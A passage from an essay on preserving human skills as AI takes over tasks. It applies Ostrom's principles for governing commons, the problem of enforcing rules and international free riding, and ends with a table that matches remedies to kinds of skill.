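Schools can avoid some of this by choosing one tool for a whole class, though pupils can still use another at home. A government could require all companies to make guidance the default for certain users, such as children, so that no company lost customers by complying. If users could turn guidance off, most of the burden on experts would disappear, but the rule might also lose much of its effect, since many users would probably give in to temptation as the chess students did.

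### Professions that govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed for themselves, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who belongs to the group and what it shares.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what members have to contribute is in proportion to what they get.
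3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are members of the group or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups handle local matters within larger ones.

A licensed profession already meets several of these conditions, since it has a register of members, a disciplinary committee and the government's permission to run both. Surgeons could agree to do a few operations a year without AI, watch one another do them and offer retraining to anyone who did badly. Only someone who kept failing would lose the right to operate. The public as a whole has no register, and its members have no practical way to watch one another, so this approach wouldn't preserve people's ability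 to judge politicians.

The second condition is the hardest for professions to meet. The fishermen Ostrom studied had more fish later if they limited their catch, but surgeons who keep up their unaided skill mostly protect patients, so they have less reason to set strict rules for themselves. A profession may also use its powers to keep newcomers out, so a government that lets it set its own standards should keep some control over how many people it trains.

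Professional norms can help even without penalties. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, urges company pilots and owners who fly their own turbine aircraft to follow the FAA's guidance on manual flying, though it doesn't bind them. Kallel and El Louadi would replace Ostrom's graduated penalties with graduated recognition for people who add to shared knowledge. Recognition suits voluntary work such as writing documentation, but withholding it is too weak a response when pilots can't land by hand.

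### Who enforces the rules

Enforcing a rule is itself a public good. Suppose someone in the 1,000-person game has secretly let the skill lapse, and a neighbour can get her to take it up again by reporting her. Reporting her would bring each person 0.02, or 20 in total, but the neighbour would get only his own 0.02. If reporting is more trouble than that, he won't do it, even if he wants the rule to work. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Penalising people who fail to report others doesn't solve it, because somebody would then have to report the people who stayed silent.

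One answer is to pay inspectors out of a compulsory tax. If inspectors in the game cost 1 per person, everyone would still get 21 instead of 8. But someone has to make sure the inspectors do their job. When the auditors looked at US airlines, the FAA hadn't told its inspectors how to judge whether pilots were getting enough manual practice.

Enforcement is easier when people check one another for their own benefit. Ostrom described irrigation systems in which farmers take turns using the water. Each farmer watches the one before him, because any delay leaves him with less water. Pilots who share a cockpit and repair crews who work with high voltages have a similar reason to care about each other's skills. Regular drills let them find out safely when a colleague is out of practice.

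Voters have to check the government. If they could no longer judge what their officials were doing, they would have trouble maintaining the kind of state Kulveit wants, one aligned with its citizens. Political judgement is therefore an especially risky skill to lose, since people need it to maintain the institutions that preserve other skills.

### Firms and countries that don't comply

A rule that raises costs can drive business to firms that don't have to follow it. If one country makes translation agencies train beginners, their customers can switch to cheaper agencies abroad. Grid operators and hospitals face much less foreign competition. Their country also gets most of the benefit of their skilled staff, so it can maintain those skills without waiting for a treaty.

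Countries have more reason to free ride on knowledge that crosses borders. One that stops doing medical research can still read what others publish. Kallel and El Louadi point out that practical skill is harder to transfer, so such a country may eventually lose the ability to understand and use what it reads. That gives it some reason to keep its own experts, but not to do its full share of the research. International agreements are therefore most useful for shared research and any general limit on AI, and least necessary for keeping the people who run a country's electricity supply.

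The table matches remedies to kinds of skill.

| Kind of skill | Example | Most suitable remedy | Who pays | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits mainly its holder | Mental arithmetic | None, or a tool that guides people who want to learn | The learner | Users switch the guidance off |
| Every practitioner needs it | Flying an airliner by hand | Required practice and tests without automation | Airlines, then passengers | Pilots learn the test but not the skill |
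| A few people need it, in emergencies | Restarting a power grid | A paid reserve with unannounced drills | Electricity customers | Budget cuts in quiet years, or a reserve that outlives its purpose |
| Beginners learn it on the job | Drafting contracts | A levy that pays for beginners' supervision | Employers in the industry | Money goes to training that firms would have provided anyway |
| People can write it down | Fixing a new software bug | Public archives with credit for contributors and paid editors | Employers, charities or taxpayers | AI-written contributions overwhelm the editors |
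| Most citizens need it | Judging a government's record | Teaching and practice without AI at school | Taxpayers | Adults stop practising after they leave school |
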